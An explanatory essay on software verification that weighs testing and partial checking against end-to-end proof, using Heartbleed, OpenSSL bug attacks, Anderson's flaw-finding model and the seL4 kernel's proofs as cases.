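# The case that only end-to-end proof suffices against intelligent adversaries

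## Testing, partial checking and proof

Software verification means establishing that a program does what its makers intend. Most makers run a program on a range of inputs, fix what goes wrong and release it, and the flaws they missed show up later as crashes and wrong answers. When software guards money, secrets or machinery, attackers also search it for flaws, and a single one may let them in. How much checking such software needs is an old dispute in computer security. The answer depends on what each kind of checking can establish, and a short routine can show the differences.

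When two computers hold a connection open, either one may send the other a small message to check whether it is still there. The message starts with one byte for its type and two bytes for a length, *n*, the sender's count of the bytes of content that follow. The receiving routine copies *n* bytes of content into a reply and sends it back. If a sender writes 500 in the length field but supplies only four bytes of content, a routine that doesn't check *n* copies those four bytes and the next 496 bytes of memory, which may include passwords.

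OpenSSL, a widely used toolkit for encrypting internet connections, had this flaw, known as Heartbleed, until April 2014. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards institute NIST, traces how it works. The code doesn't check the length field before passing it to the copying function as a size, so the function can read up to 64 kilobytes past the end of the message and leak sensitive data. The fix is essentially one comparison. The routine may continue only if 1 + 2 + *n* + 16 ≤ *L*, where *L* is the number of bytes that actually arrived and 16 accounts for padding at the end of the message. Without the padding, the condition is 3 + *n* ≤ *L*.

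### What each method establishes

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the actual output with the expected output. It shows only that the program works on those inputs. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, observes that many developers test almost entirely with correct input. The flawed routine works perfectly on such input, where *n* matches the content. Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help here, because tests can run every line of the routine and still miss a fault caused by a missing line. Testing every possible input is also impractical. A message with only sixteen bytes of content has 2¹²⁸ possible contents, and Wheeler estimates that one fast processor would need 13.5 sextillion years to test a trivial program on that many inputs.

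Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer soon produces messages whose length field is too large, but a routine that reads too far often sends a longer reply instead of crashing. Wheeler therefore counts ordinary fuzzing among the methods that would have missed Heartbleed, though fuzzing combined with a check on memory addresses could have caught it. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw with an extended fuzzer on 2 April 2014, twelve days after a team at Google had found it by reading the source code.

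Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover many inputs at once. Most of the tools look for patterns that tend to accompany flaws, and their makers do not promise to find every flaw. Nearly all of them missed Heartbleed. Synopsys' *detecting heartbleed with static analysis*, from the makers of the Coverity analyser, explains that their analysis needed evidence that the data came from an untrusted source, which was hard to find in the program text. Wheeler reports that another firm, GrammaTech, could trace data inward from the network but did not do so because it was too slow in practice. Some analysers do guarantee to find every flaw of a given kind, which amounts to proving one property, but they usually need a lot of human help.

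Bounded checking covers every input up to a chosen size. The checker turns the program and the desired property into a logical formula and searches for an input that breaks the property. If the search shows there is none, the property holds for every input within the bound. With a limit of 64 on both the length field and the content, a bounded checker would find the missing comparison at once.

Suppose, though, that a programmer adds the comparison but stores the sum 3 + *n* in a two-byte variable, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535 before wrapping around to zero. For *n* = 65,535, the stored sum is 2, so the comparison succeeds and the routine leaks as before. No length up to 64 causes this, so the bounded check passes.

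A proof covers every input by reasoning about all of them together. For a sound version of the routine, the argument is short. The last byte copied is at position 3 + *n*, and the comparison has succeeded, so 3 + *n* ≤ *L* and the last byte lies inside the message. With the two-byte variable, an engineer attempting the proof gets stuck at showing that 3 + *n* ≤ *L*, because the comparison uses the stored sum, which equals 3 + *n* only while *n* is at most 65,532.

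A tired reader checking a proof on paper might accept a faulty step. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tools it surveys guard against this. People and automated tools may construct a proof by any means, and a small program, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects each step. As long as the checker is correct, a mistake in the larger tools cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

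Partial checking is any method that examines only some of a system's inputs, properties, layers or components. Testing, fuzzing, bounded checking and static analysis are examples, as is a proof that covers only one part of a system.

### What the proof is about

A proof needs a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. For the example, it fits in a sentence: if the message really contains at least *n* bytes of content, reply with the first *n* of them, and otherwise send nothing. Halfrost's *TLS & DTLS Heartbeat Extension* reproduces the internet standard for these messages, which gives the same rule in English: the receiver silently discards any message whose length field is too large.

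A program is functionally correct when it meets its specification on every input. Memory safety is a narrower property, requiring only that the program never read or write memory it should not. A routine that returned the content in reverse order would be memory-safe but functionally incorrect. It would also leak nothing, so someone who cares only about leaks may settle for a proof of memory safety.

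The reasoning also rests on a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the hardware, language, environment and attacker. The model defines, for example, what it means to copy a byte or to store a sum in two bytes. If the model treated every stored number as an integer with no upper limit, the routine with the two-byte variable would pass the proof but still leak in practice.

The model's assumptions about what the attacker can send, observe and compute are called the adversary model. A natural choice here lets the attacker send any bytes at any time and read the replies, but it omits how long the replies take. If the response time depended on a secret key, an attacker could learn about the key by timing the replies, even if their contents were correct. Leaks through timing, power use or shared hardware are called side channels, and a proof whose model omits time does not cover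 them.

The proof's guarantee also depends on the surrounding code. The routine compares 3 + *n* with *L*, but other software received the message and worked out *L*. The verification boundary separates code that a proof covers from code that it does not. If the software that works out *L* is outside that boundary and gets *L* wrong, the proved routine will leak. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the real system: the specification, the model, the proof checker and other tools, the hardware, and any unproved code on which the proved code depends.

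### The layers of a program

A flaw can enter at any of several layers. The top layer is the security property, here that a sender gets back only bytes that it sent. Next are the design, described in the specification, and the source code that programmers write. A compiler translates the source code into compiled code, the numeric instructions that the hardware at the bottom layer carries out. A design may permit a leak that the property forbids. A programmer may omit a comparison that the design requires, as happened in OpenSSL, and a faulty compiler may drop one that the programmer included.

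Refinement is the relation that ties the layers together. A detailed description refines an abstract one when the abstract one allows everything that the detailed one can do. Writing B for the set of possible behaviours, the aim is to prove

B(compiled code) ⊆ B(source code) ⊆ B(specification).

If no behaviour in the largest set sends back a stray byte, then none in the smallest does, so the compiled code needs no separate check for stray bytes. Secrecy needs more care, because real heartbeat messages end in random padding, and a specification that allowed any padding would also allow a program that filled it with a key.

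An end-to-end proof is a machine-checked proof that links stated security properties to the code that runs, with no unproved step between. It ends at a model of the processor, because mathematics can only be applied to a description of a chip, not the chip itself. A proof that stops at the source code is not end-to-end, because the compiler remains in the trusted base. Heiser (2007), in *Your system is secure?*, was uncomfortable placing that much trust in something as large and complex as a typical C compiler. Heiser's two alternatives were to carry the refinement one step further, down to machine code, or to use a compiler that comes with its own proof. Ringer and colleagues describe one such compiler, CompCert.

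### Chosen inputs and the first demands for proof

How much a leftover flaw matters depends on who supplies the inputs. In the routine with the two-byte variable, only three of the 65,536 possible lengths cause a leak when the message is short. Line noise that randomly changed the length field would produce one of those three about once in 22,000 corrupted messages, but an attacker who has read the code can send 65,535 on the first attempt.

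Military computing had to address the difference between accidents and deliberate attacks in the 1960s, when many users began to share one machine. In 1967, Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency told a conference that designers had to regard users' programs as hostile (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Five years later, in a report that an officer named Roger Schell had commissioned for the Air Force, Anderson (1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*) attributed the weakness of existing systems to designers who had allowed only for accidents. "Tiger teams", groups with permission to attack a system, had succeeded in every known attempt. Anderson noted that if one had failed, the only possible conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown.

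After one break-in, the owners and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 years of labour. The next team still got in with less than one person-week of effort. Anderson's panel called patching known faults futile as a way to get the security the Air Force wanted. It asked instead for a mechanism that checked every access to data, that no program could tamper with, and that was small enough to analyse completely.

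Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, named the old practice of finding and patching holes the "penetrate and patch treadmill", and explained that it favours the attacker because the designer has to find all the holes, while the enemy needs only one that remains. Schell had taken part in attacks on Multics, which had the best security design of any system the team had encountered. A user could change a request after Multics had checked it but before Multics carried it out. The manufacturer corrected every flaw the team reported, but the team broke into the new version through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell also objected to estimates that reduced the threat to a single probability, since they could be based on the unstated assumption of a random incident when the real danger was a planned one.

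Schell's remedy was the security kernel, a small body of code and hardware that controls all access to information and follows a mathematical model of who may see what. Theorems about the model showed that no program outside the kernel could cause a leak, even through attacks the designers had never thought of. Schell called the design "penetration-proof", but the term applied only to the design. The builders of a prototype of about 1,000 instructions, which was running in 1974, had verified the model mathematically but relied mostly on careful engineering and testing for the code. A tiger team failed to break the prototype, but by Anderson's own reasoning that is weak evidence that it was secure.

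The obvious next step was to prove the code as well. In 1979 G.H. Nibaldi of the Mitre Corporation, a defence research organisation, outlined a series of assurance levels for operating systems. The fourth level required proof of the design, the fifth added proof of the source code, and the sixth and highest added analysis of the compiled code. Nibaldi thought that proof should eventually extend to the hardware. The fifth and sixth levels proved too expensive. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate from the period that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that fewer than 200 people could do the work. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would take one specialist roughly seven to twenty years.

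The Department of Defense's (1985) evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, required less than end-to-end proof. Their highest class, A1, required a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, connected by a mixture of formal and informal argument. A manual mapping was enough to connect the specification to the source code. The Orange Book covered proof of the source code, along with the correctness of compilers and hardware, in a section on what might come after A1.

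That compromise drew criticism at once. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, wrote in 1985 that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone has shown that the running program implements it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought the demand to prove everything from the hardware up was untenable, because a vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished. Neumann thought proof was most useful for exposing bad designs, and considered code proofs irrelevant if the specification was wrong. Heartbleed supports Boyer and Moore's position, because the written standard had the right rule and the code left it out.

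Two decades after the Orange Book, the international standard for security evaluations was the Common Criteria, and even its top level still relied on testing to show that code matched a proved design. Heiser, whose group was then completing a proof of the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, concluded, "If complete formal verification is possible, it must become a requirement."

Those who take the strict position, following Heiser, hold that software facing a capable attacker needs an end-to-end proof, because partial checking always leaves flaws that such an attacker will find. Critics reply that the attacker will then target the specification, the formal model and the surrounding code that the proof does not cover. Others, whose view is closer to Neumann's, hold that layering several partial checks gives enough security for much less money.

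## The argument that attackers will find what partial checking misses

The argument for the strict position has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Partial checking leaves some flaws in any program of realistic size.
2. An attacker chooses the program's inputs instead of drawing them at random.
3. One exploitable flaw is enough to defeat the program's security.
4. A capable attacker will find such a flaw before the defender removes it.
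5. Therefore only a proof that covers every input and every layer suffices.

Schell made most of this argument in 1979, and people who build verified software still argue in much the same terms. Galois, which develops verification tools, published the essay *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* in 2026 in response to the news that Mozilla had used AI models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month. Galois thinks defenders will lose a race to find and patch bugs, for the reason Schell gave, and calls proof "the last patch you need". In *Provable Security*, Klein, Murray and colleagues wrote on behalf of the group that verified the seL4 kernel that "security implementation proofs are doable and should be done". For them, part of a proof's value is "to know when you are done".

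Cryptographers tend to make this argument more cautiously. In *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software*, Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne conclude that even the most advanced testing cannot guarantee correct code. They want extremely critical software to have both thorough tests and a mathematical guarantee.

### Rare flaws and chosen inputs

Suppose that a routine gives a wrong answer on one random input in 2⁶⁴. A tester who runs a billion random inputs a second needs, on average,

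2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

to see a single failure. A whole year of such testing has less than a 0.2% chance of producing one.

OpenSSL contained a flaw this rare for ten years. Its code for squaring very large numbers could lose a carry, the digit that passes from one column to the next in long multiplication. Steinbach and colleagues give the probability as 2⁻⁶⁴ on 32-bit processors. On 64-bit processors it was 2⁻¹²⁸, so the same tester would need about 10²² years to find the flaw.

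An attacker who has read the code can often work out a failing input, such as the length of 65,535 in the heartbeat example, and send it straight away. Steinbach and colleagues therefore judge a flaw mainly by whether an attacker can trigger it and observe the result, and less by how often it appears in normal use. Public-key cryptography is vulnerable on both counts, because strangers supply many of the messages and keys that the program computes with and can often see whether it accepts or rejects them.

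But testers can read the code too. Suppose the routine fails when two 32-bit words of the input are all ones. Uniformly random inputs hit that case once in 2⁶⁴ tries, but a tester who sets each word to all ones a quarter of the time hits it once in sixteen. Steinbach and colleagues recommend biasing inputs this way, towards values that produce carries. The figure of 585 years applies to uniformly random testing, and a tester who suspects a lost carry may need only seconds.

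The premise that partial checking leaves flaws holds in a weaker form. The tester has to guess what kind of mistake the programmer made, and passing tests don't reveal a wrong guess. Steinbach and colleagues collected 53 hard-to-find flaws in cryptographic software, most of which the projects' own tests had missed. The collection is good evidence that such flaws reach users, but it can't show what share of all flaws testing catches, because it leaves out the ones that were easy to find.

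### How a wrong product reveals a key

In November 2007 the cryptographer Adi Shamir announced in a research note that a single multiplication error could expose a secret key. Hodges (2007), in *fyi*, forwarded the note to a cryptography mailing list. The attack works on RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains an exponent *e* and a number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, with *p* the smaller. Anyone who learns *p* can work out the private key.

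Suppose a processor gets only one product wrong, that of the words *a* and *b*. To save time, many RSA programs decrypt a message separately modulo the primes *p* and *q*, keeping only the remainder after division by each, and then combine the results. The attacker takes a number close to √*n*, which lies between *p* and *q*, replaces two of its low-order words with *a* and *b*, and sends the result as a message *m* for decryption.

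Dividing *m* by *p* leaves a scrambled remainder in which *a* and *b* are unlikely to appear. But *m* is smaller than *q*, so the remainder modulo *q* is *m* itself. The program now squares both remainders, and in squaring the second it multiplies *a* by *b*. The combined answer *y* is therefore right modulo *p* and wrong modulo *q*. A correct answer raised to the power *e* would give back *m*. With this one, *yᵉ* − *m* is a multiple of *p* but not of *q*, so

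gcd(*n*, *yᵉ* − *m*) = *p*.

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly, so a single message is enough to break the key. Exhaustive testing could not have ruled out the fault, because a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs.

### The flaw in OpenSSL's elliptic-curve code

Shamir, Eli Biham and Yaniv Carmeli published a full account in 2008 under the name "bug attacks". Four years later Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues (2012), in *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack*, reported the first successful one against a real system. Their target was version 0.9.8g of OpenSSL, and in particular its code for elliptic curves, a form of public-key cryptography that calculates with points on a curve. The coordinates of the points are numbers modulo a prime. For the curve they attacked, the prime is

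*p* = 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1,

which is slightly less than 2²⁵⁶.

After each multiplication, the program has to find the remainder modulo *p*, and OpenSSL used a shortcut. After reducing the product to a few times the size of *p*, it counted the whole multiples of 2²⁵⁶ that were left, subtracted that many multiples of *p*, and kept only the lowest 256 bits. If the result was still at least *p*, it subtracted *p* again.

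A decimal version, with 97 in place of *p* and 100 in place of 2²⁵⁶, shows what goes wrong. To reduce 650, the shortcut takes the 6 from the hundreds column, subtracts 6 × 97 = 582 and gets 68, which is correct. To reduce 690, it subtracts 582 and gets 108, but it keeps only the last two digits and returns 8 instead of 11.

Because *p* is so close to 2²⁵⁶, the real shortcut failed on fewer than 10 × 2⁻²⁹ of random multiplications (about one in 54 million), so OpenSSL's random tests were unlikely to trigger a failure.

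Brumley and colleagues used the flaw to attack key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key for their session. The server holds a secret number *k*. A client sends a point *Q*, the server computes *k* times *Q*, and both sides derive the session key from the result. The server processes *k* one digit at a time, starting with the most significant. An attacker who already knows the first few digits looks for a point that triggers the faulty multiplication only if the next digit has a particular value, then opens a connection with that point. If the server makes the error, the two sides derive different session keys and the connection fails, which confirms the guess. If the connection succeeds, the attacker tries another value.

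Each search for a suitable point typically took about a hundred million trials, but the attacker could run them without contacting the server. Recovering the whole key took 633 connections on average. Brumley and colleagues demonstrated the attack on stunnel, a program that adds encryption to other programs' connections. An attacker with a server's permanent key could decrypt its past sessions and impersonate it indefinitely.

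The attack worked only if the server used the same *k* for many connections. Some configurations did so by design. In others, the standard called for a fresh *k* each time, but OpenSSL by default reused one until the application restarted.

A user had already reported the flaw to OpenSSL's developers in 2007, and a corrected version had been available since 2008. But developers had treated the flaw as minor, perhaps because nobody had shown how to exploit it, and two major Linux distributions, Debian and Ubuntu, had kept shipping the flawed code.

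More random testing would probably have caught it too. If one test in 54 million failed, running a billion tests a second and checking each result against a slower but reliable method would find about nineteen failures every second. The true rate may be well below that bound, but even a flaw a thousand times rarer would appear within about a minute. The case is therefore better evidence for the danger of chosen inputs than for the limits of testing.

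To catch the flaw in OpenSSL's shortcut, a proof had to check the code against the mathematical definition of a remainder. When Brumley and colleagues tried to prove the shortcut correct, they got stuck at the step that requires the result of the subtraction to stay below 2²⁵⁶, which is where the shortcut fails. A simpler routine that keeps subtracting *p* until the remainder is small enough passed an automatic check. They point out that OpenSSL's programmers had correctly implemented a design that was itself wrong. A proof that the code matched this design would have succeeded without preventing the key from leaking.

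### When one flaw is not enough

Three days after Hodges forwarded Shamir's note, Weimer (2007), in *fyi*, replied on the same list that real RSA programs were not vulnerable. Programs such as GnuPG and Crypto++ had dealt with the problem years before. Some "blind" each message by mixing it with a random number before decrypting it and removing the effect afterwards. Others verify a signature after creating it. Programmers introduced blinding to stop attackers from learning keys by timing decryption, but it also prevents an attacker from placing *a* and *b* where the processor will multiply them.

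A similar defence works for elliptic curves. Brumley and colleagues wrote a patch that multiplies the coordinates by a random number at the start of the calculation, with little loss of speed. The faulty multiplication can still happen, but the attacker can no longer make it depend on the next digit of *k*. This blinding in effect makes the attacker's chosen inputs random, and a very rare flaw is close to harmless when inputs are random.

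However, blinding only works where the mathematics lets the program undo the randomisation. Nobody could have blinded the length field that caused Heartbleed, because the program needs the value the sender wrote. The defence also has to be in place before the attack, and the elliptic-curve code in OpenSSL 0.9.8g had nothing that stopped this attack.

Steinbach and colleagues also note that some of the flaws in their collection never became serious vulnerabilities, because other parts of the system limited the damage. So the premise that one flaw is enough is reliable only for flaws that no other defence covers. The defender may not know which flaws those are, since by assumption nobody has found them yet.

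### A million flaws and a thousand hours

The remaining premise is that a capable attacker will find a flaw before the defender does. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) gives the example of a product like Windows 2000 with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. (This Anderson was a Cambridge computer scientist, not the author of the 1972 Air Force report.)

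Let *M* be that average. If the tests are random, each hour has a chance of 1/*M* of finding a given flaw, so the flaw survives *T* hours with probability (1 − 1/*M*)ᵀ, which is very nearly e^(−*T*/*M*). The chance that *T* hours of testing will find it is therefore

1 − e^(−*T*/*M*).

With *M* at a billion hours and a million flaws in the product, the formula gives these results:

| Hours of testing | Chance of finding a given flaw | Expected number of flaws found |
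|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 10 million | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 632,000 |
| 3 billion | 95% | 950,000 |

Anderson's attacker has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, enough to find one flaw on average. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, and can test for 10 million hours a year. Anderson writes that after a year the defender will have found 100,000 flaws and have a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. Those results would take 100 million hours, so the 10 million figure is probably a slip. With 10 million hours, the defender's chance would be about 1%.

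Even if the defender spends 100 million hours in a year, 100,000 times as many as the attacker, the attacker has about a 60% chance of ending the year with at least one flaw that the defender has not found. Anderson says the defender will find the attacker's first flaw after ten years, but the probability under the formula is only 63%. By then the attacker can expect to have found ten flaws, with three or four still unknown to the defender. To be 95% confident of having found any particular flaw, the defender needs three billion hours, three million times the attacker's yearly effort.

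The example treats all flaws as equally useful to an attacker. Anderson also considers the case where only 1% of them affect security. The attacker then needs a hundred times as many hours, which might come from a hundred volunteers or from trading with other attackers, but the defender's chance of having found any particular flaw stays the same.

It also treats all flaws as equally rare, which is less realistic. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) drop that assumption in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. Testing soon removes the common flaws and leaves the rare ones, so progress slows. They show that after *T* tests of a large program, the chance that the next test fails is roughly *k*/*T*, where *k* is a constant smaller than the initial number of flaws. Doubling the number of tests therefore only halves the failure rate, which agrees with IBM's records of bugs in its mainframe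 systems.

It follows that an attacker who runs *A* further tests, where *A* is much smaller than *T*, can expect to find about *kA*/*T* flaws. If *k* is 1,000, the attacker needs only a thousandth of the defender's effort to expect to find one. Brady and colleagues also observe that when one team finishes with a program and passes it to another tester, the new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. An attacker is in much the same position.

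The formula depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. If better tools let everyone test ten times as fast, *A* and *T* both grow tenfold and the attacker's expected number of flaws does not change. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) reaches a similar result about publishing source code. Under the standard assumptions of such models, openness helps attackers and defenders equally in finding flaws. A more capable attacker therefore does not by itself make the premise true, since the defender may have gained the same capability.

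Nora Ammann of the British research agency ARIA, writing in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), thinks that AI models that find bugs will help attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders also have to get their fixes installed. Until then, attackers can exploit the bugs, as they could have with the elliptic-curve flaw while Debian and Ubuntu shipped the old code.

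Anderson saw two more promising options for the defender. The first is a single change that removes many flaws at once, such as a new compiler that prevents every stack overflow, a common error in which data overruns the memory set aside for it. The second is to make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its flaws, which is also a hope behind layered checking. Neither requires a proof, but Anderson doubted that vendors would take the second option soon, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers away. Anderson blamed insecurity on perverse incentives at least as much as on technical weakness.

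The premise that a capable attacker will find what partial checking misses is therefore strongest for large systems with many flaws of many kinds, which are also the hardest to prove correct. It is much weaker for a small kernel or a single cryptographic routine, which is likely to have fewer flaws.

### Necessary and sufficient

The conclusion that only a complete proof suffices combines the claim that such a proof is necessary to keep a capable attacker out with the claim that it is sufficient. All four premises concern software without a complete proof, so they can support only the claim that proof is necessary.

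Even that claim doesn't quite follow, because an unproved program may have no exploitable flaws left. The routine behind Heartbleed stopped leaking as soon as its programmers added the right comparison, whether or not anyone proved it correct. But the owner of an unproved program has no way to know that no flaws remain, and Klein and colleagues stressed that knowledge as the benefit of proof. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what an owner can know than about whether a break-in will happen. That may be reason enough to want a proof when deciding whether to expose a program to a capable attacker.

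Supporters of proof are mostly careful about claiming that it suffices. Klein and colleagues write that absolute security will never come, and their own kernel, seL4, shows one reason why a proof of functional correctness falls short of it. They had already proved that seL4's code did what its specification required. When they examined whether the specification enforced its own access rules, they found two violations. In one, a program with permission only to read a thread (a running task) could also gain permission to change it. The proof still held because the specification allowed this. The designers simplified the kernel's interface to remove both problems, and adapting the earlier proof took less than one person-week.

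A proof that starts from the security property would catch such mistakes, but it would still be limited by its formal model. Klein and colleagues expected that their hardware models would remain too abstract to capture every leak through caches and devices, and they did not yet see how to prove that nothing leaks through timing. Galois comes closest to claiming that proof is sufficient when it talks of a last patch, but it promises only to eliminate entire classes of vulnerability from critical components.

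These supporters also do not ask for a proof of every line of code. In the systems Klein and colleagues have in mind, the kernel keeps components apart and lets them communicate only through defined channels. Components that could break the security policy need a proof down to their code. The others, which might include a complete copy of Linux, may do anything the kernel permits. Klein and colleagues built a network router along these lines and found that such a device could need fewer than 1,500 lines of trusted code besides the kernel, while running a million or more lines of older software. The demand to prove every layer is much more modest when it covers so little of the system, but it relies on the kernel to confine everything else.

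## What a complete proof covers: the seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can reach all memory and every device. It can confine other programs because they run in user mode, where code can reach only what privileged code has granted it. An attacker who takes control of the kernel therefore controls the whole machine. Such an attacker could steal passwords even from a password manager that had been proved correct, because the kernel can read the memory that holds them.

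Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults. A microkernel runs as little code as possible in privileged mode. Device drivers, file systems and network software run in user mode alongside the applications, so an attacker who takes over the network software can reach only what that software could.

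A flaw in the microkernel still exposes everything that runs on it. Heiser points out that three commercial systems based on microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and by the same rule of thumb an unproved kernel of that size would contain between 10 and 36 bugs.

seL4 does very little. It runs threads, gives each program its own view of memory, passes messages and signals between programs, and shares out processor time. To request anything, a program must present a capability, which is a token that refers to one object and carries certain rights over it. The kernel doesn't even manage memory. At start-up it hands all free memory to the first program, and from then on any program that wants a new thread must supply the memory for it from its own share. No program can therefore starve another by making the kernel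 run out of memory.

### From the specification to the C code

The proof of functional correctness connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does and leaves out how. The executable design adds the data structures and algorithms, in enough detail that most of it corresponds one to one with the C code. The third description is the C code itself, interpreted through a formal model of the C language. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, explains that the group proved the connection in two stages, which combine into one theorem. In the notation for refinement, it is

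B(C code) ⊆ B(executable design) ⊆ B(abstract specification).

In words, whatever the C code can do, on any sequence of calls and interrupts, the abstract specification allows.

These sets of behaviours are infinite, so nobody can compare them item by item. The usual method is to reason about one step at a time. Engineers define a relation *R* that pairs each detailed state with the abstract state it represents. It might pair a chain of linked records in memory, for example, with a simple list of waiting threads. They then prove, for every kernel operation, that

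if *R*(*s*, *a*) holds and the code can step from *s* to *s′*, then the specification can step from *a* to some *a′* for which *R*(*s′*, *a′*) holds.

If the two descriptions start in matching states, they still match after one step, and so after two, and after any number.

Most of these steps depend on invariants, which are facts that hold whenever the kernel runs. For example, every record in a queue refers to an existing thread. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel and its proofs, notes that programmers can also use invariants to identify which checks they can safely leave out.

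Before seL4, most proofs about practical kernels covered only a model of the kernel, not its code. Klein's example is INTEGRITY, which had passed an evaluation at a high level of the Common Criteria. Its proof used a very precise model of the code, but the correspondence between that model and the C code relied on methods other than proof. Heiser lists INTEGRITY among kernels with critical vulnerabilities, though the flaws may not have been in the evaluated version.

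While the seL4 proof was incomplete, the group marked each gap with "sorry", which makes the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL accept a statement without proof. The group removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

### From C to the running code

At that point the proof still relied on the compiler, GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The group chose to extend the refinement to machine code, one of two remedies Heiser had considered in 2007. After GCC has compiled the kernel, automatic tools work out what the machine instructions do and prove that they behave as the earlier proof assumed the C code would. This method is called translation validation. GCC can have bugs as long as its output for this kernel is correct, but the check has to run again whenever the kernel changes.

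Heiser gives another reason to check the compiler's output against the interpretation of C used in the proof. The definition of C is ambiguous, so even a compiler proven correct could produce the wrong kernel if its developers interpreted the language differently from the people who verified the C code.

This step adds the link B(binary) ⊆ B(C code), which is somewhat weaker than the others. It works only at moderate levels of compiler optimisation, and it relies on several automatic solvers as well as Isabelle/HOL's small proof checker.

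### Integrity, confidentiality and noninterference

Functional correctness alone does not make a kernel secure, as the two access violations in seL4's specification showed. The security proofs therefore start from an access policy, which specifies each component's authority over the others. In *It's Time for Trustworthy Systems*, Heiser, Murray and Klein define two properties in terms of that policy. Integrity limits what the running thread can change, and confidentiality limits what it can read or infer.

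The group also proved that, for any well-formed policy, no sequence of kernel calls gives a component more authority than the policy allows. The proof is needed because programs can pass capabilities to one another while the system runs, which could otherwise break a policy that held at start-up.

Integrity is a property of individual executions, so refinement preserves it, as it did the rule against stray bytes in the heartbeat example. The group could therefore prove integrity for the specification alone, and it would then hold for the code without further proof.

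Confidentiality is harder to prove, because reading doesn't change the system's state. To show that a thread has learned nothing about a secret, we have to compare executions that differ only in the secret and check that the thread sees the same thing in each. Refinement can break this kind of property, as it could with the random padding in heartbeat messages.

Suppose the specification lets the kernel leave either 0 or 1 in a register that a thread can read. Let *O*(*v*) be the set of values the thread may find there when another component's secret bit is *v*. Under this specification,

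*O*(0) = *O*(1) = {0, 1},

so the thread seems to learn nothing. But a kernel that copies the secret bit into the register also refines the specification, since it only ever leaves a 0 or a 1. For that kernel, *O*(0) = {0} and *O*(1) = {1}, and the thread can read the secret.

Refinement can therefore break confidentiality if the definition requires only that the two sets be equal. It cannot break a stricter definition, which requires every value in *O*(0) to equal every value in *O*(1), because refinement can only remove values from the sets, and removing values cannot create a pair that differs. The specification in the example does not meet the stricter definition, so it would have to be changed to give the register a single value, say 0, before any proof about the code could begin.

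Heiser and colleagues formulated confidentiality so that refinement preserves it, which let them work on the specification again. Under this stricter definition, the specification cannot leave open any choice whose outcome a thread might notice, including when the thread runs. The confidentiality theorem therefore holds between domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on a fixed schedule, rather than between every pair of threads. Until this year, developers had to build one schedule into the kernel for the system's whole life. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has designed and verified a way to load different schedules as the system runs, for example with longer turns during start-up.

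Integrity and confidentiality together give noninterference, which means roughly that a component can affect or observe another only through channels the policy allows. This theorem justifies running an unproved copy of Linux beside a small trusted component. It does not cover leaks through timing.

The theorem also depends on someone setting up the system as the policy describes. If a developer gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other, the kernel will permit those writes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a remedy available in some configurations. Developers use a formal language called capDL to specify which components should hold which capabilities, and a verified program sets up the system to match at start-up.

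### What the proofs cost

The original proof of functional correctness took about 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or roughly 24 lines of proof per line of code. Klein puts the whole project at about 25 person-years. About twelve of those went into the kernel proof, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Heiser's more recent figure for the kernel proof is eleven person-years.

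At 220 working days a year, twelve person-years comes to about three lines of C a day, which is no faster than the old estimate of two to six lines. The seL4 group had much better tools than the specialists of the 1970s, but they seem to have used them to produce a more detailed, machine-checked proof rather than to save work.

Klein calculates that the kernel proof cost less than $350 per line, or about $700 if the whole project is counted. The quoted price for an evaluation at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria was $1,000 per line, and that level does not require a proof of the code. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the evaluations mostly concern security properties rather than functional correctness, and verification is only part of the work of certifying a product.

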